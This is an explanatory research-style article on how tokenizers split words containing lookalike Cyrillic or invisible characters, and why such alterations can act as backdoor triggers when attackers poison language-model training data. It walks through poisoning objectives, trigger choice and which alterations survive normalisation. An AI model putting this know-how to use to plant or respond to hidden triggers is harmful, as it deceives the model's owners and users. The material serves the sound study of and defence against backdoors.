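# How subword tokenization turns altered characters into backdoor triggers that language models learn easily

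## What are tokens, triggers and backdoors?

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and can later set off with a particular input, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so its owner may run it for a long time without noticing anything. A trigger can be an odd word, a fixed sentence or a style of writing. It might also be something a human reader cannot see, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one that looks the same. The model could still detect the change because it receives text as a list of numbers, not as shapes on a screen.

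### From characters to numbers

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's open-source tokenizer, uses the example sentence "tiktoken is great!", which has 18 characters, counting the spaces and the exclamation mark. Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's writing systems, gives every character a number called its code point. The letter t is 116, i is 105 and e is 101. Programmers usually write code points in base 16 with "U+" in front, so e is U+0065.

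The code points then become bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the encoding that almost every web page uses, writes each code point as one to four bytes. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each, so the sample sentence is 18 bytes long. Cyrillic letters take two bytes and Chinese characters take three, according to a University of New Mexico guide.

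A model could read those bytes directly, and a few do. Most don't because, as Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, using only 256 possible units turns text into very long sequences, and a model can attend to only so many units at once. Code points would give shorter sequences, but there are about 150,000 of them and the standard keeps growing. The usual compromise is a subword tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed, numbered vocabulary, and may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The models that Land and Bartolo (2024) examined in *Fishing for Magikarp* have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

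OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Their numbers are 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. The space before a word usually belongs to that word's token. The split depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, not on rules of English. GPT-4's tokenizer has a different vocabulary and divides "tiktoken" into "t", "ik" and "token".

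The last step is embedding, in which the model uses each token number to look up a row in a table. The table has one row for each vocabulary entry, which makes 50,257 rows in GPT-2. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training, and everything the model computes about the sentence starts from these vectors. The number 2212 contains no information about spelling, so if a model can report that " great" contains an e, it learned that from its training text.

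How well a row is trained depends on how often its token appears in the training data. Land and Bartolo note that in models with separate input and output tables, a training step doesn't change the input row of a token that is absent from that step's text, except through weight decay. Many training set-ups apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters towards zero. The input row of a token that never appears therefore stays near its random starting value or drifts towards zero.

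### Same appearance, different bytes

Here is the word "great" three times, the second with a Cyrillic е and the third with a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen.

| On the screen | What the text contains | UTF-8 bytes (base 16) |
|---|---|---|
| great | Latin letters only | 67 72 **65** 61 74 |
| grеat | Cyrillic е, U+0435, in place of Latin e | 67 72 **D0 B5** 61 74 |
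| great | zero-width space, U+200B, after the r | 67 72 **E2 80 8B** 65 61 74 |

The code point U+0435 is 1077 in decimal, or 10000110101 in binary, which is too long for one byte, so UTF-8 uses two. It puts the first five binary digits after the marker 110, which gives the byte D0, and the other six after the marker 10, which gives B5. The zero-width space has a larger code point and needs three bytes.

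Token 2212 stands for six bytes, a space followed by 67 72 65 61 74 ("great"). Neither altered version contains that sequence, so the tokenizer must use other tokens for the word, and the model looks up different rows of its embedding table.

*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) took its lookalike characters from Unicode's list of confusable characters, which has many substitutes for Latin letters. Those for e include an Abkhazian letter, a packaging symbol and a blackletter e. A foreign letter inside a word is weak evidence of tampering, because alphabets also get mixed without an attacker. Uzbek, for example, is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software that reads scanned pages confuses the two. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) has a test set with 359 such confusions, of which 184 are a single swapped letter.

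### What a backdoor does

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned a small open model (trained it further on a narrow task) to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar began a fraction of the training examples with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and changed their target answers to agree with the user's suggestion. The resulting model answers correctly unless the phrase appears, in which case it agrees with a user who suggests Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and security specialists call the misbehaviour the payload.

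Adding such examples to the training set is data poisoning. Write $M$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct output, $\tau$ for the trigger, $x \oplus \tau$ for the input with the trigger worked into it, and $y_t$ for the output the attacker wants. The attacker has two aims:

$$M(x \oplus \tau) = y_t \quad\text{for triggered inputs}, \qquad M(x) = y \quad\text{for all others.}$$

Li and colleagues put both into a single training objective:

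$$\min_M \;\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(M(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in D^p} \ell\big(M(x\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big)$$

$D$ is the clean data, $D^p$ is the poisoned data, and $\ell$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The first sum keeps the model useful, and the second installs the backdoor. Li and colleagues use the first sum to distinguish a backdoor from plain poisoning, which may just ruin the model.

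Once the planted examples are in the training set, the victim's ordinary training minimises both sums together, so the attacker doesn't have to run this optimisation. In the scenario Li and colleagues describe, the attacker puts text on websites that developers crawl, knows nothing about the model's design and controls less than 3% of the data. An attacker can also train the model and publish its weights for others to download. This gives the attacker far more control, so results from one setting don't necessarily apply to the other.

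### How researchers score an attack

Three numbers come up in nearly every experiment. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) defines them for a classifier, a model that assigns labels to texts.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's chosen output. The count should include only inputs whose true label is something else:

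$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs, true label} \neq y_t,\ \text{that the model labels } y_t}{\text{all triggered inputs with true label} \neq y_t}$$

Without that restriction, an attack on film reviews with the target "positive" would get credit for every review that was already positive. Even with it, a model with no backdoor will score above zero, because any classifier makes mistakes. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) measured 4.2% on such a model in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, using their version of the measure, the label flip rate. An attack success rate of 5% on that task would therefore be almost no evidence of a backdoor.

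Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the model gets right. It measures the second aim and should be compared with the accuracy of a model trained without the poison. Khilar's models stay at about 0.88 on clean questions while a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00. For tasks without a single right label, researchers use the task's usual score instead, such as a translation-quality score.

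The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has planted. The absolute number can matter as much, and it also depends on the size of the dataset. At a rate of 1%, the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, would include 69 planted ones, and the 22,500 IMDB reviews that Kirci and Gursoy used would include 225. Researchers also test very different rates, from 1% to 30% in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026). Success at 30% is little evidence that an attacker who can plant only a few web pages would succeed.

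Backdoor attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a text that has another label and changes that label to the target, so a hateful post containing the trigger is labeled "not hateful". Anyone who reads that example can spot the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already have the target label. This is harder to notice. It is also harder to carry out, Kirci and Gursoy explain, because the rest of the text already accounts for the label, so the model has little reason to rely on the trigger.

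### Three things that "rare" can mean

Explanations of why some triggers work so well tend to appeal to rarity, and the word covers quite different situations.

A rare token is a vocabulary entry that seldom appears in a given training set. The standard example is "cf", one of five short strings that Kurita and colleagues used as triggers, each of which occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. They avoided common words because a trigger like "the" would activate the backdoor constantly and expose the attack, and because later fine-tuning on ordinary text would overwrite the behavior attached to it. Their attack relied on publishing poisoned weights, and they put triggers into half of their poisoning data, so their results are not evidence about small poisoning rates. A few thousand occurrences still provide a fair amount of training, so the embedding row for "cf" is probably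 far from untrained.

A rare sequence is an unusual order of tokens that may each be common. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" is split into four tokens, "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". He gives no counts for them, but the colon at least is very common, and hardly any text contains all four in that order. The Cyrillic е may well be another example. It is one of the most frequent letters in Russian, so it appears very often in the training data of a multilingual model, but very seldom between "gr" and "at". The embedding rows for all these tokens can be well trained, and the model has to learn the combination.

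An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that the model never or almost never saw during training. The best-known example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J, which another team trained on different text with GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. Whether a token is under-trained therefore depends on the model and can't be determined from the vocabulary alone. Under-trained tokens are also called glitch tokens, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) still finds them in current models.

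The first definition includes the phrase "under discussion" because language models usually train twice, first on a huge general corpus and then on a small set for a specific task. A Cyrillic token can be frequent in the general corpus but missing from a few thousand English film reviews. To someone who poisons the reviews, it is a rare token that already has a well-trained row. The same swapped letter might produce any of the three kinds of rarity, depending on the tokenizer and both datasets.

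### The claim as a chain

The idea that altered characters make good triggers assumes that altering a character changes the tokens, that the new tokens form a rare pattern, and that models easily learn rare patterns as triggers. Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

1. From altered character to changed tokens. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* takes it as given that one changed character can produce a completely different split. How different depends on the tokenizer's rules ("How does a tokenizer split a word after one character is changed?") and on whether its vocabulary has the new character at all ("What happens to characters the vocabulary does not contain?").
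2. From changed tokens to a rare pattern. Changed tokens need not be rare. Ordinary typos change them as well, and the internet is full of typos. "Which tokens has a model barely been trained on?" deals with the extreme case, where an entry has had almost no training.
3. From a rare pattern to an easily learned trigger. This is the least obvious link, since a model might just as well ignore something it has hardly ever seen. "Why do models learn rare-token triggers from few examples, and do they keep them?" goes into the evidence.

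The section "Have altered characters been shown to work as triggers?" covers experiments that test the whole chain, starting with Li and colleagues' work on lookalike letters. Success in those experiments would not by itself show that the tokenizer is responsible, because the bytes D0 B5 are unusual in the middle of an English word however a model reads them. If the changed tokens cause the effect, models that read raw bytes should be harder to backdoor this way. "Are byte-level and tokenizer-free models less exposed?" compares the two kinds of model.

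## How does a tokenizer split a word after one character is changed?

A changed character almost always changes the tokens. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, describe an open-source tokenizer library of that name, which they designed to satisfy this equation:

$$\text{Decode}(\text{Encode}(\text{Normalize}(text))) = \text{Normalize}(text)$$

Normalisation cleans up text before a tokenizer encodes it into tokens, and decoding turns the tokens back into text. If an alteration survives normalisation, the model receives different tokens, because the decoder can't produce two different texts from the same tokens. This isn't guaranteed when the tokenizer replaces a character with the unknown token, a single placeholder, because the original character is then lost.

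The size of the change depends on the splitting method and the vocabulary the tokenizer learned, not on the equation alone. One altered letter can swap a single token for another or break a word into six pieces. Nearly all current language models use some version of BPE or the unigram method (Meister, 2026, *TokEval*), and BPE is more common. A third method, WordPiece, matters here because BERT uses it. Researchers often fine-tune BERT, a 2018 Google model, as a classifier, including in backdoor experiments.

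### Byte-pair encoding

BPE began in 1994 as a file compression method that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes with a single unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words. Translation systems at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a way to handle words outside them.

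Tokenizer training starts by splitting every word into single characters plus an end-of-word mark. The program counts all neighbouring pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece wherever it occurs, and repeats. In the demonstration code from Sennrich and colleagues, the corpus contains "low" 5 times, "lower" twice, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The pair e and s occurs 9 times, so the first merge produces "es". The next two merges produce "est" and then "est" with the end-of-word mark, each also occurring 9 times. The pair w and e initially occurred 8 times but now occurs only twice, because the e after w in "newest" has become part of "est". The most frequent remaining pairs are l with o and o with w, at 7 each, so the next two merges produce "lo" and "low".

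Training a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer produces a list of merges in the order they were learned, and the only setting is how many to learn. To encode new text, the tokenizer first splits it into single characters. It then finds the earliest-learned merge that applies anywhere in the text, applies it at the leftmost place it fits, and repeats until no merge applies. Hugging Face's implementation instead applies the chosen merge everywhere before it looks at the list again. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) proves that the two versions give the same tokens if every multi-character piece used in a merge was itself built by an earlier merge, which is always true of a list learned from a corpus.

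Here is a toy list of four merges, in order:

1. l + o → lo
2. lo + w → low
3. e + r → er
4. low + er → lower

The word "lower" goes through all four merges and becomes one token. In the typo "lpwer", p replaces o, so merge 1 has no l followed by o to join. Merge 2 needs "lo" and merge 4 needs "low", so they fail too. Only merge 3 still works, which leaves the four tokens l, p, w and er.

For the lookalike version, "lоwer" with a Cyrillic о, the split depends on whether the tokenizer starts from characters or bytes. Many current BPE tokenizers start from UTF-8 bytes. That makes no difference to the first two words, but the Cyrillic о (U+043E) is two bytes, D0 BE, so with the toy list the word becomes five tokens: l, D0, BE, w and er. A tokenizer whose training text included Russian would almost certainly merge D0 and BE, since о is the most common letter in Russian, giving four tokens. Tokenizers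 differ in whether they merge the bytes of less common characters. One of the measures in Meister's test suite is the share of multi-byte characters whose bytes end up in more than one token.

The missing merges follow from the structure of the list, which Sawada and Goyal (2025) describe in *Train It and Forget It* as a hierarchy. If a tokenizer first learns "an" and later learns "ant" from "an" and "t", it can only reach "ant" through "an", so blocking a merge also blocks every merge that depends on it. Each merge that applies reduces the number of tokens by one, so a word with five single-byte letters has five tokens minus the number of merges that still apply. The table shows the result of replacing each letter of "lower" in turn with an x, which appears in none of the four merges.

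| Word | Merges that no longer apply | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| lower | none | lower |
| xower | lo, low, lower | x, o, w, er |
| lxwer | lo, low, lower | l, x, w, er |
| loxer | low, lower | lo, x, er |
| lowxr | er, lower | low, x, r |
| lowex | er, lower | low, e, x |

The effect of changing one character depends on which merges need that character. Sawada and Goyal give the example of "quantize", which a tokenizer might split into "qu", "an" and "tize" by merging a + n, z + e, i + ze, t + ize and q + u. With only those five merges, replacing the final e with x blocks three of them, because "tize" is built from its right-hand end, and the word becomes the six tokens "qu", "an", "t", "i", "z" and "x". Replacing the initial q with x blocks only one merge and gives the four tokens "x", "u", "an" and "tize". The change at the end has a larger effect here because of how this word's tokens are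 built, not because of its position as such.

Changing a character can also allow a merge that wasn't possible before. One of the example lists in Berglund and van der Merwe has the merges a + b, a + bc, b + c and ab + c, in that order. In the string "abc", a merges with b first, and then "ab" merges with c to make "abc". If x replaces a, then b merges with c instead, which gives x and "bc", a token that never appeared when the original string was tokenized. Real lists have tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, so this must happen a lot, and an altered word will often come out in fewer and longer pieces than the toy example suggests.

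BPE learns merges only for pairs that are frequent in its training text, so it splits a word with a typo differently from one with a foreign letter. The pair l and p is common in English ("help", "alpha"), so a real tokenizer may well have a token for it, and the typo "lpwer" would then consist of familiar pieces in an odd order. Latin l next to Cyrillic о appears in hardly any text, so BPE is very unlikely to have learned a merge for that pair. The foreign letter then stays separate from both neighbours and splits the word in two, which produces a rare sequence even if each token in it is common.

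Sennrich and colleagues wanted one set of merges for English and Russian, which use different alphabets. They converted the Russian text into Latin letters, learned the merges on the combined text, and converted the merges back into Cyrillic. They also left infrequent pieces out of their translation model's vocabulary, partly because of noise from foreign alphabets.

Tokenizers also split unaltered words. Berglund and van der Merwe show that GPT-2's tokenizer divides "vessel" into "ves" and "sel", and "aboard" into "ab" and "oard". A model constantly processes fragments like these and has to learn what they mean in combination. An altered word stands out only if its combination of fragments is unusual, which is more likely with a foreign letter than with a common typo.

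### The unigram method

BPE produces one split and has no way to compare it with others. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, wanted several possible splits of the same sentence, each with a probability, and proposed the unigram method to get them. Every piece $x$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ has a probability $p(x)$, and these add up to 1. The method assumes that pieces occur independently of each other, so the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and the tokenizer picks the split with the highest product:

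$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(x_i), \qquad \mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{S}(X)} P(\mathbf{x})$$

$\mathbf{x}$ is a split of the text $X$ into the pieces $x_1$ to $x_M$, and $\mathcal{S}(X)$ is the set of all splits of $X$ that the vocabulary allows.

To learn the vocabulary, the program starts with far more pieces than it will keep, typically all the characters in the corpus and its most frequent substrings. It estimates the probability of each piece, calculates how much less probable the corpus would be without it, and discards the least useful pieces, about a fifth of the total. It repeats this until the vocabulary is small enough. It never discards single characters, so every word in the corpus has at least one possible split. In *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, Land and Pinter (2025) compared the published description with the SentencePiece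 code and found several differences in the details, though many of the settings they varied had little effect on the result.

Tokenizers add the log-probabilities of the pieces instead of multiplying their probabilities. In the small corpus in Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, all the possible pieces have a total count of 210 and "ug" has a count of 20, so its probability is 20/210 and its log-probability is about −2.4. Log-probabilities in real vocabularies are much lower. A value of −5 means roughly one token in 150, and −8 means one in 3,000.

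In the toy example, "lower" has a log-probability of −8, "low" −7, "er" −5, the letters l, o, w, e and r −6 each, and p −7. The rest of the vocabulary doesn't matter here. As a single token, "lower" scores −8. Splitting it into "low" and "er" scores −7 − 5 = −12, which makes the split about 55 times less probable. In the typo "lpwer", the only multi-letter piece available is "er", so the best split is l, p, w and er, which scores −6 − 7 − 6 − 5 = −24.

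Checking every possible split would be slow, because the number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. SentencePiece, which uses the unigram method by default, first finds all the vocabulary pieces that match some part of the text and arranges them in a network, as *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022) explains. It then uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best path through the network. The algorithm goes through the text once from left to right, and at each position it keeps only the best score of any split that ends there and the last piece of that split. At the end, it follows those pieces back to the start to recover the best split.

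| Position | "lower" | "lpwer" | "lоwer" with Cyrillic о |
|---|---|---|---|
| after letter 1 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| after letter 2 | −12 | −13 | −24 |
| after letter 3 | −7 (uses "low") | −19 | −30 |
| after letter 4 | −13 | −25 | −36 |
| after letter 5 | −8 (uses "lower") | −24 (uses "er") | −35 (uses "er") |

The last column needs a score for a character that isn't in the vocabulary. In *SentencePieceUnigramModel.cs*, Microsoft's C# version of the SentencePiece encoder, that score is the lowest score in the vocabulary minus a penalty of 10. A Rust version, *sentencepiece-rs 0.2.2* on docs.rs, has the same constant. The lowest score in the toy vocabulary is −8, so the Cyrillic о gets −18 and the best split of the whole word scores −6 − 18 − 6 − 5 = −35.

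The penalty does not affect this split, because every possible split has to cover the Cyrillic letter and, in the toy vocabulary, gets the same −18 for it. The code adds the unknown option only where no single-character piece matches, so the penalty could change a split only if the vocabulary had a longer piece containing the letter but not the letter itself. Kudo's rule about keeping single characters is meant to avoid that. If the tokenizer has byte fallback, it replaces the unknown character with its byte tokens after the search, so the byte tokens' scores do not affect the split. The final result would be l, D0, BE, w and er, the same five tokens as with BPE.

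A multilingual vocabulary would contain the Cyrillic о as a normal piece. If it were as common as the Latin o, with a log-probability of −6, the word would score −6 − 6 − 6 − 5 = −23, which is higher than the ordinary typo's −24. The mixed-alphabet word would score higher even though it is surely rarer, because the method treats all pieces as independent and so applies no penalty for putting a Cyrillic letter between two Latin ones. The tokenizer's score therefore isn't a good measure of how unusual the word will be for the model, which does take the order of tokens into account.

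### WordPiece

WordPiece tokenizers, at least as BERT uses the term, simply output the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then do the same with the rest of the word. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) points out that "wordpiece" originally referred to a BPE-like method, and Kudo notes that this earlier method chose its merges by likelihood instead of frequency. Matching the longest entry can also be fast. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020) presents a version whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

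With the pieces of the toy example as its vocabulary, the longest-match rule finds "lower" at once. It finds no entry beginning with "lp", so it splits "lpwer" into l, p, w and er. The other two methods give the same results, except that BERT puts two hash signs before any piece that doesn't start a word. BERT treats the Cyrillic о differently. When nothing in the vocabulary matches the next part of a word, it discards the pieces it has found and replaces the entire word with the unknown token.

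Longest match can also move the boundaries in the unaltered part of a word. *MaxMatch-Dropout* illustrates the algorithm with a vocabulary of "a", "b", "c", "d", "abc" and "bcd". With this vocabulary, "abcd" splits into "abc" and "d". Changing the first letter to d gives "dbcd", which splits into "d" and "bcd". The last three letters are the same in both strings, but b and c now belong to a different token. Both strings have two tokens, so comparing token counts would miss the change.

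### What happens before the split

All this assumes that the altered character reaches the splitting algorithm. Many tokenizers clean up the text first, and some alterations don't survive.

Unicode often has more than one way to write what most people would consider the same character. The letter é can be a single code point or an e followed by a combining accent. Japanese text often contains full-width Latin letters, which are wider versions with their own code points. Unicode defines several normalisation forms to reconcile these variants, and SentencePiece uses one called NFKC by default. NFKC turns a full-width ｅ into an ordinary e and joins letters with their combining accents. Kudo and Richardson note that their library implements only a subset of NFKC, and that the results can depend on the version of Unicode. Users can also add rules. SentencePiece stores the rules in the same file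 as the vocabulary, so a given tokenizer file always treats a given text the same way.

NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. It merges characters that Unicode treats as variants of each other, such as an ordinary e and a bold mathematical e, but the Cyrillic е belongs to a different alphabet. Mapping the lookalikes to Latin would also ruin Russian text, since only some Russian letters have Latin lookalikes and most words would end up mixing the two alphabets. Li and colleagues took their lookalikes from Unicode's list of confusable characters, which NFKC doesn't use.

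Some tokenizers also convert text to lower case or strip accents. The "uncased" version of BERT does both. The table shows how each step treats different ways of altering the e in "great".

| Alteration | NFKC | Lowercasing | Accent stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width ｅ (U+FF45) | becomes e | unchanged | unchanged |
| Bold mathematical 𝐞 (U+1D41E) | becomes e | unchanged | unchanged |
| Capital E | unchanged | becomes e | unchanged |
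| Accented é (U+00E9) | unchanged | unchanged | becomes e |
| Cyrillic е (U+0435) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space after the r | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Typo: a w for the e | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

When these steps change a Cyrillic letter, they produce another Cyrillic letter. Lowercasing turns the capital Е into the small е, and accent stripping turns ё into е. The zero-width space survives all three steps, but BERT's tokenizer also deletes invisible formatting characters, including the zero-width space. OpenAI's GPT tokenizers apply no Unicode normalisation, so every alteration in the table changes their tokens.

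Any alteration that a tokenizer undoes is useless as a trigger for a model with that tokenizer. The poisoned example would look to the model like the same text without the trigger, just with a wrong label. An attacker who doesn't know which model will train on the data would presumably prefer alterations that most tokenizers leave alone, and a Cyrillic letter is a safer choice than a full-width one. (Whether a developer should add stricter normalisation as a defence is a question for a later section.)

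Most tokenizers next cut the text into words or similar chunks and split each chunk separately, so the tokens of the words on either side of an altered word usually stay the same. Berglund and van der Merwe point out that the BPE rule is global, because it looks for the best merge anywhere in the text, but that cutting at spaces usually makes this irrelevant. Exceptions include Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, and program code with its unnecessary spaces removed. SentencePiece doesn't cut the text first. It replaces each space with a visible symbol (U+2581), which it treats as a normal character. But Land and Pinter found that it rejects candidate pieces with a space in the middle, so in English a change in one word can't affect the pieces of the next.

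How a tokenizer cuts the text matters for invisible characters. GPT-2's rule keeps a run of letters together, whatever alphabet they come from, and separates letters from digits and from other symbols. A Cyrillic letter counts as a letter, so "lоwer" stays in one chunk. A zero-width space is neither a letter nor a space, and the rule cuts the word around it. With the toy merges, putting a zero-width space between "low" and "er" gives low, E2, 80, 8B and er, with both halves of the word intact. Putting it after the l gives seven tokens: l, E2, 80, 8B, o, w and er. (The bytes would be fewer tokens if the tokenizer had merges for them, which is likely for a character that turns up as often on web pages as this one does.)

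### One altered word in several tokenizers

The table compares four tokenizers that all know the pieces of the toy example but handle other characters differently. The first starts from bytes and has only the four toy merges. The second, a BPE tokenizer, also has a merge for the two bytes of the Cyrillic о. The unigram tokenizer applies NFKC and has byte fallback. The WordPiece tokenizer strips accents, as uncased BERT does, and uses the unknown token.

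| Text | BPE, English merges | BPE with Cyrillic о | Unigram with NFKC | WordPiece, accents stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| lpwer (typo) | l, p, w, er | l, p, w, er | l, p, w, er | l, p, w, er |
| lоwer (Cyrillic о) | l, D0, BE, w, er | l, о, w, er | l, D0, BE, w, er | unknown token |
| lｏwer (full-width ｏ) | l, EF, BD, 8F, w, er | l, EF, BD, 8F, w, er | lower | unknown token |
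| lówer (accented ó) | l, C3, B3, w, er | l, C3, B3, w, er | l, C3, B3, w, er | lower |

The typo is the only altered word that all the tokenizers split the same way, and only because their toy vocabularies are so small. The Cyrillic version produces five tokens, four tokens or one, depending on the tokenizer. The full-width letter produces six tokens in two of the tokenizers and has no effect in a third. An experiment on lookalike triggers in BERT is therefore weak evidence about a GPT-style model, and vice versa, because the same text produces quite different tokens. Finding out how a real tokenizer splits an altered word requires running it on that word.

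The same vocabulary can split a word differently depending on the encoding method. Sawada and Goyal encode "quantize" in three ways with one BPE vocabulary. Replaying the merges gives "qu", "an" and "tize". Taking the longest match from the left gives "quanti", "z" and "e". Using the fewest tokens gives "quant" and "ize". Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024) prove in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* that some vocabularies generalise well to new text under one encoding method and fail under another.

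Tokenizers trained on the same data with different methods also split words differently. Land and Pinter trained unigram and BPE tokenizers on samples of text in six languages, with vocabularies of about 32,000 entries. On average, the unigram tokenizers needed 54.0 million tokens for the training text and the BPE tokenizers 53.8 million. But the unigram tokenizer split English words at about 61% of the boundaries between their meaningful parts, such as the one between "book" and "s", compared with about 19% for BPE. The two would probably also split an altered word in different places, although Land and Pinter didn't test that.

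The way the same letters are split can change how a model handles them. Kudo lists five ways to encode "Hello World" with a single vocabulary. Two of them are three tokens long, one numbered 13586, 137 and 255 and the other 320, 7363 and 255. Kudo explains that a translation model treats these as completely different inputs and has to learn from its training data that they mean the same thing. Meister cites an experiment in which having a string as one vocabulary entry, instead of two tokens, raised the probability that a model gave it by up to 17 times. Other work that Meister cites found that models with subword tokenizers are sensitive to typos.

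Sawada and Goyal tested the effect of the split directly by giving Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 150,000 vocabulary entries, prompts split into single characters. This changed the tokens but left the letters the same. Accuracy fell from 0.869 to 0.860 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 0.656 to 0.624 on MMLU, a broader exam-style test. Scores fell much more on tasks with longer outputs. The score for translation from Czech to English fell from 0.685 to 0.520, and a measure of how closely the model's continuations of scientific abstracts resembled human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.399.

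So the model could still understand most of a question in which every word had an unfamiliar split, at least well enough to pick an answer. These prompts contained no foreign letters, and splitting every word in an unfamiliar way is far more extreme than altering one word. But the result suggests that one altered word in otherwise normal text would do little harm to the model's understanding of the rest. This helps an attacker, because the altered tokens can be distinctive enough to serve as a signal without making the text hard for the model to use.

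## What happens to characters the vocabulary does not contain?

A vocabulary consists mostly of words and parts of words and has room for only some of Unicode's characters, so a tokenizer needs a rule for the rest. According to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025), it can refuse the text, drop the character, or replace it with something else. Language-model tokenizers nearly always replace the character, and dropping it mostly happens by mistake.

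A tokenizer can replace a character missing from its vocabulary with a single placeholder, as in BERT, or with the character's own bytes, as in most current models. This choice limits how many altered characters a model can tell apart, and therefore how specific a trigger can be.

### One placeholder for the whole word

In "grҽat", the Abkhazian letter ҽ (U+04BD) replaces the e. If BERT's vocabulary has no entry for ҽ, the whole word becomes the unknown token, even if "gr" and "at" are in the vocabulary.

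A single character outside the vocabulary makes the model lose the whole word. "A grҽat film" and "a tҽrrible film" both become "a", the unknown token and "film", so a classifier of film reviews loses the most informative word in the sentence. Lookalikes, emoji and letters from other scripts all have this effect if the vocabulary doesn't contain them.

Whether a lookalike becomes the unknown token depends on the letter and the vocabulary. BERT's original English vocabulary contains the letters of the Russian alphabet, so replacing the e in "great" with a Cyrillic е splits the word into pieces instead of producing the unknown token. Li and colleagues' attack on BERT did use the unknown token ("Have altered characters been shown to work as triggers?").

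Some unigram tokenizers also use an unknown token, but only for the missing character. Such a tokenizer might turn "grҽat" into "gr", the unknown token and "at". The model still receives most of the word, but the unknown token doesn't identify the character it replaced.

### Byte fallback

The vocabularies of Llama 2, Mistral and Google's Gemma models include an entry for each of the 256 byte values. If a character has no entry of its own, the tokenizer writes it as one token for each of its UTF-8 bytes. These byte tokens never merge with each other or with their neighbours. If the vocabulary contains "gr" and "at" but not "ҽ", "grҽat" becomes "gr", D2, BD and "at".

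Firestone and colleagues show a real case from Gemma 3. Their text is an Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed", written with the multiocular o (ꙮ, U+A66E), a symbol that occurs in a single 15th-century manuscript. Gemma's tokenizer splits the word into eight tokens:

м · ного · EA · 99 · AE · чит · ї · й

The symbol takes three tokens because its UTF-8 encoding has three bytes. The other letters are also Cyrillic, but Gemma 3's vocabulary has entries for them, including single letters such as й. A common Cyrillic lookalike therefore does not trigger byte fallback in this tokenizer and is encoded as an ordinary token in an unusual place.

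Byte fallback splits a character into all of its bytes unless a vocabulary entry contains the whole character. No entry contains two bytes of a three-byte character, for example, because SentencePiece by default allows only complete characters in its learned pieces. Llama 1, Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-3 use the same design.

### Byte-level BPE

OpenAI's models since GPT-2 use BPE that starts from bytes, which needs no separate fallback step because a rare character stays split into pieces. Firestone and colleagues also put Llama 3, Qwen, OLMo and Cohere's Command R in this group. Llama 2 used a different design, so a finding about how it handles odd characters may not hold for Llama 3.

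A tokenizer can merge some of a character's bytes but not all of them, which leaves the character split across tokens. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) gives GPT-2's tokens for the Chinese character 你 ("you"), whose bytes are E4 BD A0. The first two bytes form token 19526 and the last is token 254. GPT-2's tokenizer learned its merges from mostly English text, which evidently contained enough Chinese to merge E4 with BD but not to merge that pair with A0, even though 你 is very common in Chinese.

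Tokenizers can keep the letters of one alphabet whole and split those of another. Firestone and colleagues compare the first two words of a Serbian poem in Qwen3's tokenizer with the opening of the *Rigveda*, a Sanskrit text, in GPT-4's. The 11 Cyrillic letters of the Serbian words become five tokens, and no letter is split. The nine characters of the Sanskrit become 12 tokens. The first letter, अ (bytes E0 A4 85), is split into the tokens E0 A4 and 85, and the second, ग (E0 A4 97), into E0 A4 and 97. The fifth token contains one whole character and the first two bytes of the next.

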